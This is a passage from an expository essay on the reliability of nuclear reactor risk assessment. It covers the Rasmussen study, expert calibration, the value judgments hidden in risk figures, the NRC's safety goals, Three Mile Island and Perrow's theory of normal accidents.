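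They stated clearly that the study had not predicted the fire, but they considered a possible excuse. When a great many unlikely accidents are possible, it is no surprise when one happens. Similarly, a bridge hand of thirteen spades gets into the newspapers, although it is exactly as likely as any other hand. They said they did not know enough about the fire to tell whether the excuse applied.

### Wrong models and missing paths

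Fires are hard to represent in event trees, because the trees branch on yes-or-no questions. Fires vary in size and in how soon people put them out. Valves may also leak instead of sticking open or shut. Analysts can add more branches, but they have to decide which differences matter.

Assuming the wrong distribution mattered less when there were measurements to roughly constrain the curve. Rasmussen's team fitted lognormal curves to some data that did not look lognormal at all, but Lewis and colleagues thought the poor fits would put the estimates out by a factor of two or three at most. For the control rods, where there were only two guesses and no measurements, the same assumption helped to lower the estimate by a factor of several hundred.

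Errors can also enter after the analysts have drawn the trees and chosen the inputs. Most software for nuclear PRA finds the "minimal cutsets", the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause an accident, and calculates the probability from those. *Can We Trust PSA?* tested this shortcut and found that it gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. Better software can correct such errors, since the right answer is already implicit in the trees.

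Software cannot find an accident path that nobody has included in the model. Engineers call this the problem of completeness, meaning that an analysis may not include every accident path that matters. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, a philosophical article, illustrates the underlying point with an electrical system. Someone who knows the probability that the system will fail does not necessarily know what else can go wrong with it, such as a fire, or how likely that is.

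Analysts cannot prove that a PRA is complete. A reactor has perhaps billions of possible failure sequences, so they must select a small number to study. They can add up the probabilities of the sequences they rejected, as Rasmussen's team did, but they cannot put a bound on the probability of those they never thought of.

Lewis and colleagues accepted that mathematical completeness is impossible. As a weaker standard, they proposed that analysts show "with reasonable assurance" that they have left out only small contributions. They counted a missing sequence as significant if it would at least double the total risk.

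Operating experience can give some of that assurance. The study's estimate of the core-melt rate was less than 100 times lower than the rate that experience had already ruled out. If the team had missed a major path to an accident, the early stages of such an accident might therefore have begun to appear in operating reactors. None had appeared by 1978, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. This check is useful for missed paths that are fairly frequent, but weak for those that would occur once in 100,000 reactor-years, and enough of those could still matter to an estimate of one in 20,000.

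### How good are experts at judging probabilities?

Where Rasmussen's team had no data, they asked engineers for their judgment. Lewis and colleagues defended this because the team could not have reached any numerical conclusion without it. They gave the example of horse racing, where the final betting odds are only opinion but match the results remarkably well over time. They also noted that the engineers had estimated the probabilities of individual steps, mostly of kinds they had experience with, rather than simply guessing the probability of a core melt. But the reviewers wanted extra caution for events that nobody had experience with, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

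The comparison with racing is too favourable to reactor risk assessment. Bettors see the result of every race within minutes and lose money when they are wrong, but an engineer who estimates that a valve will stick once in 10,000 uses may never find out whether the estimate was right.

#### The fault-tree experiment

The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a fault tree leaves out, using a tree that showed why a car might fail to start (*Fault Trees*, 1978, reprinted 2012). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design. One group of college students saw six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism), plus a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. The experimenters asked everyone to imagine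 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and to say how many delays belonged to each branch.

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of the delays under "all other problems" and another 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief. One of the shorter trees left out those branches. If the students who saw it had allowed for what was missing, they would have put 46.8% under "all other problems". Instead, they put only about twice the original 7.8% there and spread the rest over the branches they could see. In a second study, students who saw a shortened tree also thought that a car was less likely to fail to start.

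The experimenters then tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

The experiment shows that people's estimates depend heavily on how someone else has divided up the problem. It does not show that fault trees make people underestimate risk, because the experimenters compared groups with one another, not with records of why cars fail to start. The full tree may instead have led people to give too much weight to causes like vandalism.

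Researchers also disagree about why people give too little weight to causes missing from a fault tree. Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). The first, availability, is that people judge causes by how easily they come to mind, and missing causes do not come to mind easily. The second, ambiguity, is that people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and so file a missing cause under a branch they can see. The third, credibility, is that people may assume that whoever drew the tree knew what to include.

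If availability is responsible, the engineers who draw the trees are prone to the problem too, because they leave out causes they cannot call to mind. Misplaced trust would mainly affect people who read the finished analysis, such as regulators and members of Congress, who may be reassured partly by a report's length and detail.

#### Overconfident ranges

Psychologists call people "calibrated" if the things they consider 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Slovic and colleagues collected evidence that people usually aren't. When researchers asked people for a range that had a 98% chance of containing some unknown quantity, the true value fell outside the range 20% to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%.

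In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers had been calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of that would have been one in 128. Their errors were probably not independent, since they were judging the same embankment and may have shared the same wrong theory. That is also a problem, because asking seven experts may then not be much better than asking one.

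Instruction helped a little. After a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration, people still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of their answers. Only 83% of those answers were correct, whereas odds of 50 to 1 imply 98%.

None of these experiments involved reactor engineers estimating failure rates. Slovic and colleagues argued that the results still applied to them, because Rasmussen's team had set its ranges using the same procedure that had produced overconfidence in the laboratory. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much wider the study's ranges should be.

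### Stating the uncertainty and testing the experts

Some analysts shared the critics' worry from early on. *Quantitative Safety Analysis*, a report from the US government's Savannah River nuclear site, describes a method designed to avoid "the false sense of security provided by a single numerical answer". Analysts generally address the problem by giving each uncertain input a probability distribution, which lists the possible values and how likely each is, and combining these into a distribution for the result.

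Carrying uncertainties through the calculation can change the central estimate as well as the range. In the generator example, suppose the analyst thinks the failure probability is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average is still 3%, and squaring that gives 0.0009 as the probability that both generators fail. But the generators are the same model, so if one has a 5% chance of failing, the other does too. The analyst should therefore square each possibility before averaging, which gives (0.0001 + 0.0025) ÷ 2, or 0.0013. The estimated frequency of core damage rises from 9 to 13 in a million years, even though the calculation includes no fire or other shared event.

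Rasmussen's team gave distributions to many inputs, but not to the most doubtful parts of the analysis. For example, the uncertainty about the control rods disappeared when the team used the square root to reduce it to a single number.

In April 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft of its next large study, *Severe Accident Risks*, usually known as NUREG-1150, which covered five plants and updated and tried to improve on the Reactor Safety Study. Where data were lacking, the study used formal expert elicitation. Panels of specialists received training in stating probabilities and then reviewed and discussed the evidence, after which each specialist gave a probability distribution in a separate interview. The analysts averaged these distributions with equal weights, so disagreement among the specialists widened the combined distribution. The commission also asked for a peer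 review of the draft.

Equal weighting gives a badly calibrated expert as much influence as a well-calibrated one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts first. In his method, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the analyst includes questions from the experts' own field that the experts can't yet answer but whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert typically gives a middle value and a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

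Suppose there are 20 such questions. A calibrated expert's ranges should miss the true answer about twice. The chance of a calibrated expert missing eight or more is about one in 2,400, so Cooke's method gives almost no weight to an expert who misses eight. Experts who give very wide ranges can pass this test without knowing much, so the method also rewards narrow ranges. The analyst then uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that have no known answer.

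This is a direct reply to the psychologists, because it measures overconfidence in the people whose judgments go into the calculation. Its weakness is that good calibration on the test questions may not carry over to the real ones. An expert may be well calibrated about pump failures, for which records exist, but badly calibrated about how molten fuel behaves under a reactor, for which there are very few. Test questions must have answers that someone can find out, but analysts most need experts for questions that usually have no such answers. The method also cannot help if all the experts have overlooked the same accident path, because the analyst will not know to ask about it.

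### Probability as degree of belief

These disputes rest on a question about what a figure like one in 20,000 means. If it is a physical property of the reactor, like its weight, it has a true value, and an analyst who replaces measurement with opinion seems to be cheating. Watson (1994), in *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis*, found this physical reading common and criticized it. It is also hard to reconcile with practice. For example, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reported that the estimated accident risks of two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner at first differed about 13-fold, but only twofold after recalculation.

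George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, had defended the alternative in *Science* in 1990. He argued that the probabilities in a safety assessment are degrees of belief, which express how confident a well-informed person should be given the evidence. On this view, expert opinion is a legitimate input, and analysts can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to combine it with data.

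For example, suppose an analyst thinks a generator's failure probability is equally likely to be 3% or 10%. The plant tests the generator 50 times, and it fails once. That result is about twelve times as likely if the true figure is 3% than if it is 10%, so the analyst should be about 92% confident that it is 3%. Someone who began with a different opinion would end up fairly close to the same answer after enough tests.

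Apostolakis also separated two kinds of uncertainty that people often confuse. Even if we knew that a generator fails to start 3% of the time, we could not say whether it will start tonight. That uncertainty is part of the model of the generator. The second kind is our uncertainty about whether 3% is the right figure and whether the model is any good, which we can reduce by learning more. An analyst who separates the two can say which part of the range further research might narrow.

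Analysts who treat probabilities as degrees of belief do not present them as measurements, which answers the charge that the numbers are pseudo-measurements. It does not make the beliefs well founded. Two careful analysts can hold different degrees of belief about the same reactor, and if there are few data, they may disagree indefinitely. Bayes' theorem also applies only to the possibilities the analyst has listed. An analyst who never thought of the air tank at Browns Ferry could have revised the valves' random failure rate after every test without discovering that the failures were not random.

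A regulator who reads "one in 20,000" can also easily forget that it is somebody's opinion, and a distribution that looks precise may do little to remind them. Some analysts would prefer a format that makes ignorance harder to overlook. Aven and Zio (2011) discuss several, including imprecise probability, in which the analyst gives a lower and an upper probability without choosing between them. For the three control rods, the analyst might report "between one in a trillion and one in a million". That is more honest than one in a billion, but a regulator would probably have to act on the upper figure, which the team had also guessed.

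Apostolakis himself did not think that regulators should rely on the numbers alone. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), he argued that quantitative risk assessments complement traditional safety methods and must include peer review. If the probabilities are beliefs, reviewers have to examine the evidence and reasoning behind them.

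## Did the analysis hide value judgments?

Philosophers and activists said that Rasmussen's team had answered ethical questions and presented the answers as engineering. One such question was whether a cancer death 20 years after an accident should count as much as a death the same week. Reviewers can examine the evidence behind an engineer's belief about how often a pump fails, but they can't use that evidence to decide how to weigh the two deaths.

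Critics had four choices in mind: which harms to count, whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as 1,000 accidents that kill one each, who bears the risk and whether they consented, and which way to err when evidence is limited. All four affected the study's executive summary, which Lewis and colleagues said was by far the part most widely read by the public and policy makers.

### The comparisons in the executive summary

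In the summary, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued with the final report, Rasmussen's team set the predicted risk from 100 reactors beside the record of other dangers. These are some of the figures, mostly for 1969:

| Cause of death | Deaths in the United States | One person's chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 55,791 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Drowning | 6,181 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Air travel | 1,778 | 1 in 100,000 |
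| Lightning | 160 | 1 in 2 million |
| Hurricanes | 93 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Reactor accidents (predicted) | none listed | 1 in 5 billion |

On these figures, a car was more than a million times as likely to kill someone as a nearby reactor was. The team also charted accidents that kill many people at once, and wrote that other accidents were about 10,000 times more likely to cause such death tolls than nuclear plants were. It said it had "made no judgment on the acceptability of nuclear risks" and left that judgment to "a broader segment of society".

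Lewis's group thought the team had hinted at a judgment anyway. It found the summary "generally soothing", and said that comparing reactors with cars, air travel and hurricanes begged "all sorts of questions", because each has an entirely different mix of risks and benefits. It would have preferred the NRC to publish any such comparison separately. It also found that people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, and wanted this discouraged. But it blamed both sides for letting social commentary corrupt the technical review.

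The charts also did not mark where each curve passed from recorded accidents to extrapolated ones, although several reviewers had asked the team to do this. The omission made the curves for other hazards look more like a historical record than they were.

### Four choices behind the figures

#### Which harms count

The charts counted only deaths that occurred soon after an accident. The team explained in a footnote that this kept the comparison consistent, because nobody had data on the long-term effects of the other accidents. That reason is weak because drownings and plane crashes cause few delayed deaths. Leaving out delayed deaths hardly changes their totals, but it removes most of the deaths from a reactor accident.

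We estimate that by leaving out cancer deaths, the charts omitted more than 99% of the deaths from an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor-year. Carolyn Miller's *The Presumptions of Expertise* (2004), an analysis of the study's rhetoric, cites the study's estimate that an accident killing ten or more people early had a one in 3 million chance per reactor-year. An accident at the more likely level of one in a million must therefore cause fewer than ten early deaths. The study put cancer deaths at that same level at 170 a year, or about 5,100 over 30 years.

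The team mentioned the cancers in the text of the summary and estimated them in the full report. Lewis's group credited it with the first systematic calculation of delayed cancers, genetic defects, thyroid damage and contaminated land. So critics can fairly say that the charts hid harms, but not that the study as a whole did.

The text did play down the cancers by pointing out that even a large accident would cause increases "difficult to detect" against the normal rate. An extra 170 deaths on top of 17,000 is a 1% increase, which might escape notice even though 170 more people would have died.

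In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette uses a story by Jonathan Glover to make a similar point about regulators who permit many small exposures. A hundred bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No single bandit noticeably harms any villager, but together they take all the villagers' lunches.

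#### One large accident or many small ones

Under the team's formula for risk, 1,000 separate deaths count the same as one accident that kills 1,000. Shrader-Frechette criticized the physicist Herbert Inhaber for making the same assumption in a study for Canada's nuclear regulator. The study found nuclear power safer than solar, and it gave 1,000 construction workers who die falling off roofs one at a time the same weight as 1,000 workers who die in a single accident at a nuclear fuel factory. Some analysts would instead count *n* deaths in one accident as *n*² deaths, because a catastrophe also disrupts society. Others object that squaring makes a person's death matter more if other people die in the same accident.

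Squaring the deaths in each accident would not alone have changed the study's comparison with cars. The study estimated that 100 reactors had a one in a million chance each year of an accident that caused 1,000 or more early deaths. Assuming exactly 1,000 deaths, that is an average of 0.001 deaths a year, or 1 a year after squaring. Car crashes, which usually kill one or two people at a time, would still total tens of thousands a year.

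The choice to square deaths matters much more if we also count cancers. Across 100 reactors, the accident with 5,100 cancer deaths had a one in 10,000 chance each year. That makes about 0.5 deaths a year, or about 2,600 if we square the deaths before multiplying by the probability. By the charts' method, which counted only early deaths, the same accident would contribute less than 0.001. Counting cancers and squaring deaths are both value judgments, and together they raise the figure more than two-million-fold without changing any estimate about a pump or valve, although the figure for cars is still higher. Someone who squares deaths because of the disruption might reasonably refuse to square cancer deaths spread over 30 years, which is also a value judgment.

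#### Who bears the risk, and did they agree to it?

According to Miller, Rasmussen's team acknowledged that risks do not always fall evenly on a population. The team classed this as a matter of "risk acceptability" and left it out because methods for analysing it were still being developed.

Shrader-Frechette argued that averages conceal unfairness. If a regulator allows a pollutant to add an average risk of one in a million a year, children, the elderly and people in dirtier neighbourhoods may face considerably more. She also doubted that people consent to many of the risks they appear to accept. Those who best understand a danger and can afford to refuse it usually do, so dangerous work goes to people with little choice, such as coal miners in parts of Appalachia where a few companies control most of the jobs. A poor town that agrees to take a waste dump may also have little choice.

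She took medicine as her model, where doctors may not impose a risky experiment on patients without their consent, even if the patients misunderstand the danger. The obvious objection is that this rule would let any one of a power station's thousands of neighbours veto it. She proposed negotiation and compensation instead, and cited a citizens' task force in Tennessee that had helped turn local opinion in favour of a store for used nuclear fuel. This is a weak precedent because Congress cancelled the Tennessee plan in 1987.

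She also attacked the Price-Anderson Act. In *Nuclear Power and Public Policy* (1980), she argued that the Act's limit on what victims could recover after a core melt denied them due process. In 1991 she added that full insurance should be cheap if a catastrophe is really so unlikely. She put possible property damage at $17 billion, so at a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, the average payout would be only $17,000 a year for each reactor.

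But an insurer might refuse to cover reactors even if it thought them safe, either because one payout could bankrupt it or because it could not tell whether the estimate was right. The second reason would support the critics' complaint about uncertainty, but not the view that the risk is high. Shrader-Frechette's limit of $640 million was also out of date, because Congress had raised it in 1988, to $9.43 billion according to Miller.

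#### Which way to err

Rasmussen's team collected 13 estimates of how often a section of one kind of steel pipe fails. Miller, citing Roger Cooke's analysis, reports that they ranged from 5 in a million to one in 10 billion per hour, a 50,000-fold difference. An analyst who uses one of the higher estimates may make the public pay for unnecessary equipment, while using one of the lower ones may leave the plant's neighbours in danger.

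Estimates of radiation's effects present the same problem. Shrader-Frechette gives the number of extra cancers, apart from leukaemia and multiple myeloma, that three models predict if a million people each receive a dose of 10 rads:

| Model of how cancers rise with dose | Extra cancers per million people |
|---|---|
| Quadratic (in proportion to the square of the dose) | 560 |
| Linear-quadratic (a mixture of the two) | 4,732 |
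| Linear (in direct proportion to the dose) | 10,630 |

She reports that a National Academy of Sciences committee saw no reason to prefer one model to another at low doses, but an analyst who has to publish one number must still choose a model.

The hidden judgments did not all favour the industry. Analysts can err toward caution without saying so, as Rasmussen's team did out of regulatory habit, although the AEC had asked for a "realistic" estimate. A regulator who does not know that an estimate is already cautious may add a second safety margin.

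### Shrader-Frechette's argument

Shrader-Frechette's general argument can be set out in six steps:

1. The evidence about a rare accident is incomplete, so analysts must decide what to count, which model to use and how to extrapolate.
2. The data do not settle these decisions, and competent analysts make them differently.
3. The decisions can change the result enough to change which risks seem acceptable.
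4. Analysts who present the result as purely factual are therefore presenting value judgments as facts.
5. People have a right to take part in value judgments about risks that others impose on them.
6. So experts should not decide by calculation alone which risks are acceptable.

The examples of the pipes and the radiation models support the first three steps. The fourth and fifth are harder to defend, because a decision that the data don't settle is not necessarily an ethical one. In one of her own examples, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino before anyone had observed it, because he wanted to preserve the conservation laws, while other physicists preferred to wait for direct evidence. They disagreed about what makes a good theory, and nobody else had much of a stake in the answer. Similarly, a reactor's neighbours have no obvious right to vote on whether failure rates follow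 a lognormal curve.

She thought that some estimates were better than others, and that analysts should test their theories by their predictions and open them to criticism from the people at risk as well as from other scientists. In *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, she argued that environmentalists could make good use of a method that many of them rejected.

### Inductive risk

The argument from inductive risk explains why a technical choice can also be an ethical one. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version in 1953. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis conclusively, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be.

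Suppose inspectors suspect that a reactor's backup pumps have a defect. Repairing them would cost $10 million. If the defect is real, leaving it alone would cause $200 million of harm on average. A regulator who wants the lowest expected cost should order the repair if the chance of a real defect is more than 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. If the expected harm were only $20 million, the threshold would be 50%, even though the evidence about the pumps is the same.

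A regulator who asks only whether the pumps are defective is likely to hide a value judgment. Shrader-Frechette (1994), in *Science, environmental risk assessment, and the frame problem*, warned that yes-or-no questions can be dangerous because the way people frame a question influences what they find. If inspectors have to answer yes or no, they can easily report "we don't know yet" as "no".

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let someone else weigh the consequences. This is what a PRA is supposed to do. Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%.

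Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's side in 2000 by looking at decisions scientists make before they have a probability to report. Her main example was dioxin research, in which pathologists examined slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as cancers makes dioxin look more dangerous.

Reactor analysts face the same kind of decision. Suppose that in 50 tests a pump fails once, and twice starts only on the second attempt. Its failure rate is 2% if the delayed starts don't count as failures and 6% if they do. If the plant has two such pumps and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is nine times as high on the stricter count.

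This gives the plant's neighbours a legitimate interest in what looks like a purely technical decision, but it does not mean that analysts should count failures according to their own moral preferences. They could agree on a rule in advance or publish both figures.

### Trans-science and public judgment

Alvin Weinberg, the reactor physicist who directed Oak Ridge, reached a related conclusion, though he was not a critic of nuclear power. In 1972 he coined the term "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One example was the effect of very low doses of radiation. He calculated that an experiment to detect a half-percent rise in the mutation rate with 95% confidence would need about 8 billion mice. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which could be measured directly only by building about 1,000 reactors and running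 them for 10,000 years.

*Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, in The New Atlantis, recounts Weinberg's view that scientists should say where science ends, and that beyond that point they had "no monopoly on wisdom". The article uses Chernobyl's death toll to show that the problem of deciding where science ends can persist after an accident. A group of United Nations and other agencies estimated 4,000 deaths by considering only people in the most contaminated areas. Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists included everyone the fallout reached and calculated at least 27,000. The estimates differ mainly because of whom they count and whether they include harms too thinly spread to detect.

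Weinberg thought some public fears did not deserve respect. Shrader-Frechette quotes him comparing "environmental hypochondria" to the hysteria behind witch hunts. Many supporters of nuclear power similarly thought that people opposed reactors because they misjudged the probabilities.

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while a group of experts put it 20th. Yet the League members and students thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. They ranked it first largely because they dreaded it and thought it could cause a disaster. The experts' rankings matched annual deaths much more closely.

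Shrader-Frechette cites another survey, by Harry Otway, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power did not differ significantly in their beliefs about its risks. They differed over its benefits, such as whether it provided cheap energy and whether society needed it. Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple, who worked on risk for the electricity industry, had cited the same research as evidence that the dispute was mostly about probabilities.

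Slovic (1997) concluded in *The Risk Game* that risk involves value judgments that go well beyond probability and consequences, so people have to negotiate the rules for measuring it. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, he called defining risk "an exercise in power". He wrote that emotion and ideology influence scientists as well as the public, and recommended that the public take part in both assessing risks and deciding what to do about them.

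The surveys show that many people care about more than the average number of deaths, but not that the public's fears are accurate. Someone who dreads a reactor disaster is partly expressing a value and partly making a forecast, which can be wrong. Shrader-Frechette sometimes blurs this distinction, as when she writes that there are no risks except perceived risks. But she also says that accident records can correct our perceptions, which assumes that perceptions of risk can be right or wrong.

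#### How the summary addressed its readers

Miller examined how Rasmussen's team tried to persuade a public that was losing faith in experts. Most of the executive summary is questions and answers, beginning with who did the study and whether a reactor can explode like an atom bomb. In Miller's reading, the format casts the reader as an anxious member of the public and the team as a "wise and trusted parent-figure". The team emphasized its expertise by mentioning its large computer, its budget and the origin of its methods in the space and defence programmes.

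Miller argues that the team made expert opinion look like data in the technical volumes. Its tables of failure rates drew on 31 sources and did not distinguish measurements from judgments. The study's references included records from test reactors and chemical plants, but also a letter from one individual to another. When critics questioned the fault trees, the team replied partly by printing letters of support from officials at NASA and elsewhere, which Miller describes as using expert opinion to justify the use of expert opinion.

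Miller's analysis helps to explain why the team's disclaimer about acceptability had so little effect. The disclaimer came after three pages that followed almost every mention of a nuclear risk with a larger risk from something else. A reassuring tone does not make an estimate wrong, however, and Miller does not claim that public opinion is as reliable as expert opinion.

### The case for separating estimates from decisions

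Defenders of PRA replied that analysts should estimate the risk as accurately as they can, and the public or its representatives should decide whether to accept it. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set out the standard version of this division in a 1983 report known as the Red Book.

Separating the estimate of risk from the decision about what risk to accept is democratic as well as convenient. If analysts raise an estimate because they are worried about people living near the reactor, they have made part of the decision themselves, and officials cannot tell how much of the number reflects evidence and how much reflects caution. Critics who want the calculation to include values have to explain whose values it should include.

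But the division is hard to maintain. According to Shrader-Frechette's *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts* (1995), a National Research Council committee complained in 1994 that the Academy's own recent risk studies had failed to keep the two tasks apart.

#### Starr's revealed preferences

Starr, an engineer, proposed in 1969 that analysts could use people's behaviour to learn which risks they accept. He compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits and estimated that people tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those others impose on them. His method therefore takes some account of consent. It also has an advantage over surveys, because people usually have to give something up to act on a preference.

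If driving is voluntary and carries a risk of one in 4,000 a year, Starr's ratio implies that people should tolerate an imposed risk of about one in 4 million. The figure for reactors in the study's executive summary, one in 5 billion, is more than 1,000 times lower than that. So accounting for consent alone would not have overturned the comparison, provided that the estimate was right and early deaths were the only harm.

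Shrader-Frechette objected that Starr had inferred what people ought to accept from what they had put up with. Past levels of risk may reflect poverty, ignorance or a lack of alternatives, and a society may reasonably demand more safety than earlier generations had. This is a strong objection to using Starr's figures as a standard, but they are still useful as evidence that people treat imposed risks differently from voluntary ones, a difference the executive summary did not account for.

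#### The NRC's safety goals

In 1986, after publishing drafts for comment, the NRC adopted safety goals in which it openly stated its own value judgment. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying promptly in an accident of any kind. For people within ten miles, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer.

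The executive summary put the yearly risk of death from all accidents at one in 1,600, so 0.1% of that is about one in 1.6 million. People can dispute this figure as too high or too low without understanding fault trees. The goals also address the complaint about the charts, because they cover cancer as well as early deaths.

The NRC's safety goals also leave out things that critics cared about. They set no limit on contaminated land, give no extra weight to an accident that kills many people at once, and use averages that can conceal a higher risk to some individuals. The cancer goal covers only people within ten miles of a plant, although fallout can travel much farther. Critics can object to these choices as policy, but the NRC did not hide them in a calculation.

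#### Mayo's reply

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, accepted that values influence risk assessments but denied that this puts the assessments beyond criticism. In a 1991 essay, she argued that we can still ask how well the evidence supports a conclusion, whatever motives or policies lie behind it. In particular, we can ask whether a study would probably have detected a danger if there had been one.

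The 300 or so reactor-years without a core melt by 1978 provide a simple example. If the true rate were one melt per 100 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be only about 5%. If it were one per 1,000, the chance would be 74%. So the record is good evidence against the first rate but hardly any against the second. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power should get the same answers, because the calculation doesn't depend on what they think of reactors.

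### Does the separation hold?

Analysis is easiest to separate from value judgments for large accidents. Analysts can publish a curve of probability against number of deaths, as Rasmussen's team did, and readers can give catastrophes whatever extra weight they like. Anyone who condenses the curve into a single average risk, such as one in 5 billion, makes that value judgment for them.

Analysts can treat different harms similarly, by reporting early deaths, cancers and contaminated land separately. They still have to decide which harms to calculate, but critics can see the list and ask for more. The executive summary failed here because of how the team presented its results. A better label and a second chart would have corrected much of the problem.

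Analysts can also show how a risk is distributed if they calculate it for particular groups and places, but no probability can show whether people have consented to it. That supports the separation, since it leaves the question of consent entirely to the decision-makers. However, it also means that decision-makers cannot justify imposing a reactor on its neighbours merely by pointing out that cars are more dangerous.

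The choice of which way to err is the hardest to separate from the estimate, because analysts make it hundreds of times before they have a result. They can rerun the calculation with another radiation model and publish both answers, but they cannot do that for every doubtful pump test, and readers could not make sense of the results if they did. Mayo's kind of check can show that some choices have little support, but the evidence on low doses left several radiation models open. In such cases analysts can at most adopt a rule, state it, and show how much a different rule would change the result.

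## Can the method count human and organizational failure?

Fault trees treat people much like pumps, with a failure rate for each kind of error. Sociologists objected that this covers only the simplest way in which people cause accidents. The critics had three kinds of failure in mind, and analysts have had very different success with each:

- **Slips.** Someone means to do the right thing but misses a step, such as reopening a valve after a test.
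- **Mistaken decisions.** A crew does exactly what it intends, but has a wrong picture of the plant. It may switch off a pump that the reactor needs. Analysts call a harmful act like this an error of commission, and a missed step an error of omission.
- **Organizational causes.** Managers rush repairs, neglect maintenance or ignore warnings from other plants, which makes many slips and equipment failures more likely at once.

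All three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, ten weeks after the NRC disowned the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall risk.

### Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, a minor fault at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped the pumps that fed water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two valves closed after a test, so no water got through for eight minutes. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

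A light on the control panel went out because the electrical signal to open the relief valve had stopped, but the operators wrongly took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the lost water. Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank where the operators' main gauge was, so the gauge showed the water level rising. Because they had been trained to fear an overfull system, the operators cut back the emergency flow. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. About half the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped.

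The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an industry fact sheet, attributes the accident to equipment failure and the operators' inability to understand the reactor's condition. Some early investigators had called it operator error. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but thought that this did not "speak to the fundamental causes". It blamed "people-related problems", by which it meant problems in the whole system that built, ran and regulated reactors.

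Before the Three Mile Island accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants built by Babcock & Wilcox, and the company had not told its customers. In April 1978 it received a report from an engineer at another utility, who asked how operators would respond if the water level rose while the pressure fell. The company took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on to the utilities running its reactors.

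### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper on the accident for the commission and developed it into the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some technologies are bound to have accidents like this because they combine two properties.

Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve made a gauge elsewhere misleading. Tight coupling means that events follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving little time to stop and think. For example, reactor fuel keeps producing heat while the operators are still working out what is wrong.

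Perrow classed a dam as tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university as complex but loosely coupled, so a problem at a university can wait. A reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. He thought that several small failures would eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and faster than anyone could understand them. He called such accidents "normal" because the structure of the system produces them, not because they are frequent.

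Perrow doubted that extra safety equipment would solve the problem, since each new device is another part that can interact with the rest. He also thought that reactor managers face contradictory demands, because they must let people on the spot improvise when a system is complex, but must make them strictly follow a central plan when it is tightly coupled. He concluded that the United States should abandon nuclear power.

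If Perrow was right, completeness is an especially serious problem for reactor PRAs. But his theory does not give an accident rate. An accident that is bound to happen eventually may happen once in 1,000 reactor-years or once in a million, and a regulator needs to know which. Perrow also did not offer a way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is hard to test whether systems with more of both have more accidents.

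Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in 2001 that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. He thought the company and the regulator had received clear warnings and mishandled them through ordinary bad management. The nine earlier stuck valves support this view. His reading is more hopeful than Perrow's, because better management could have prevented the accident, but it is no less of a problem for PRA, since an analyst in 1978 would have had to estimate the chance that a manufacturer would fail to act on a warning.

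### Had the analysts seen it coming?

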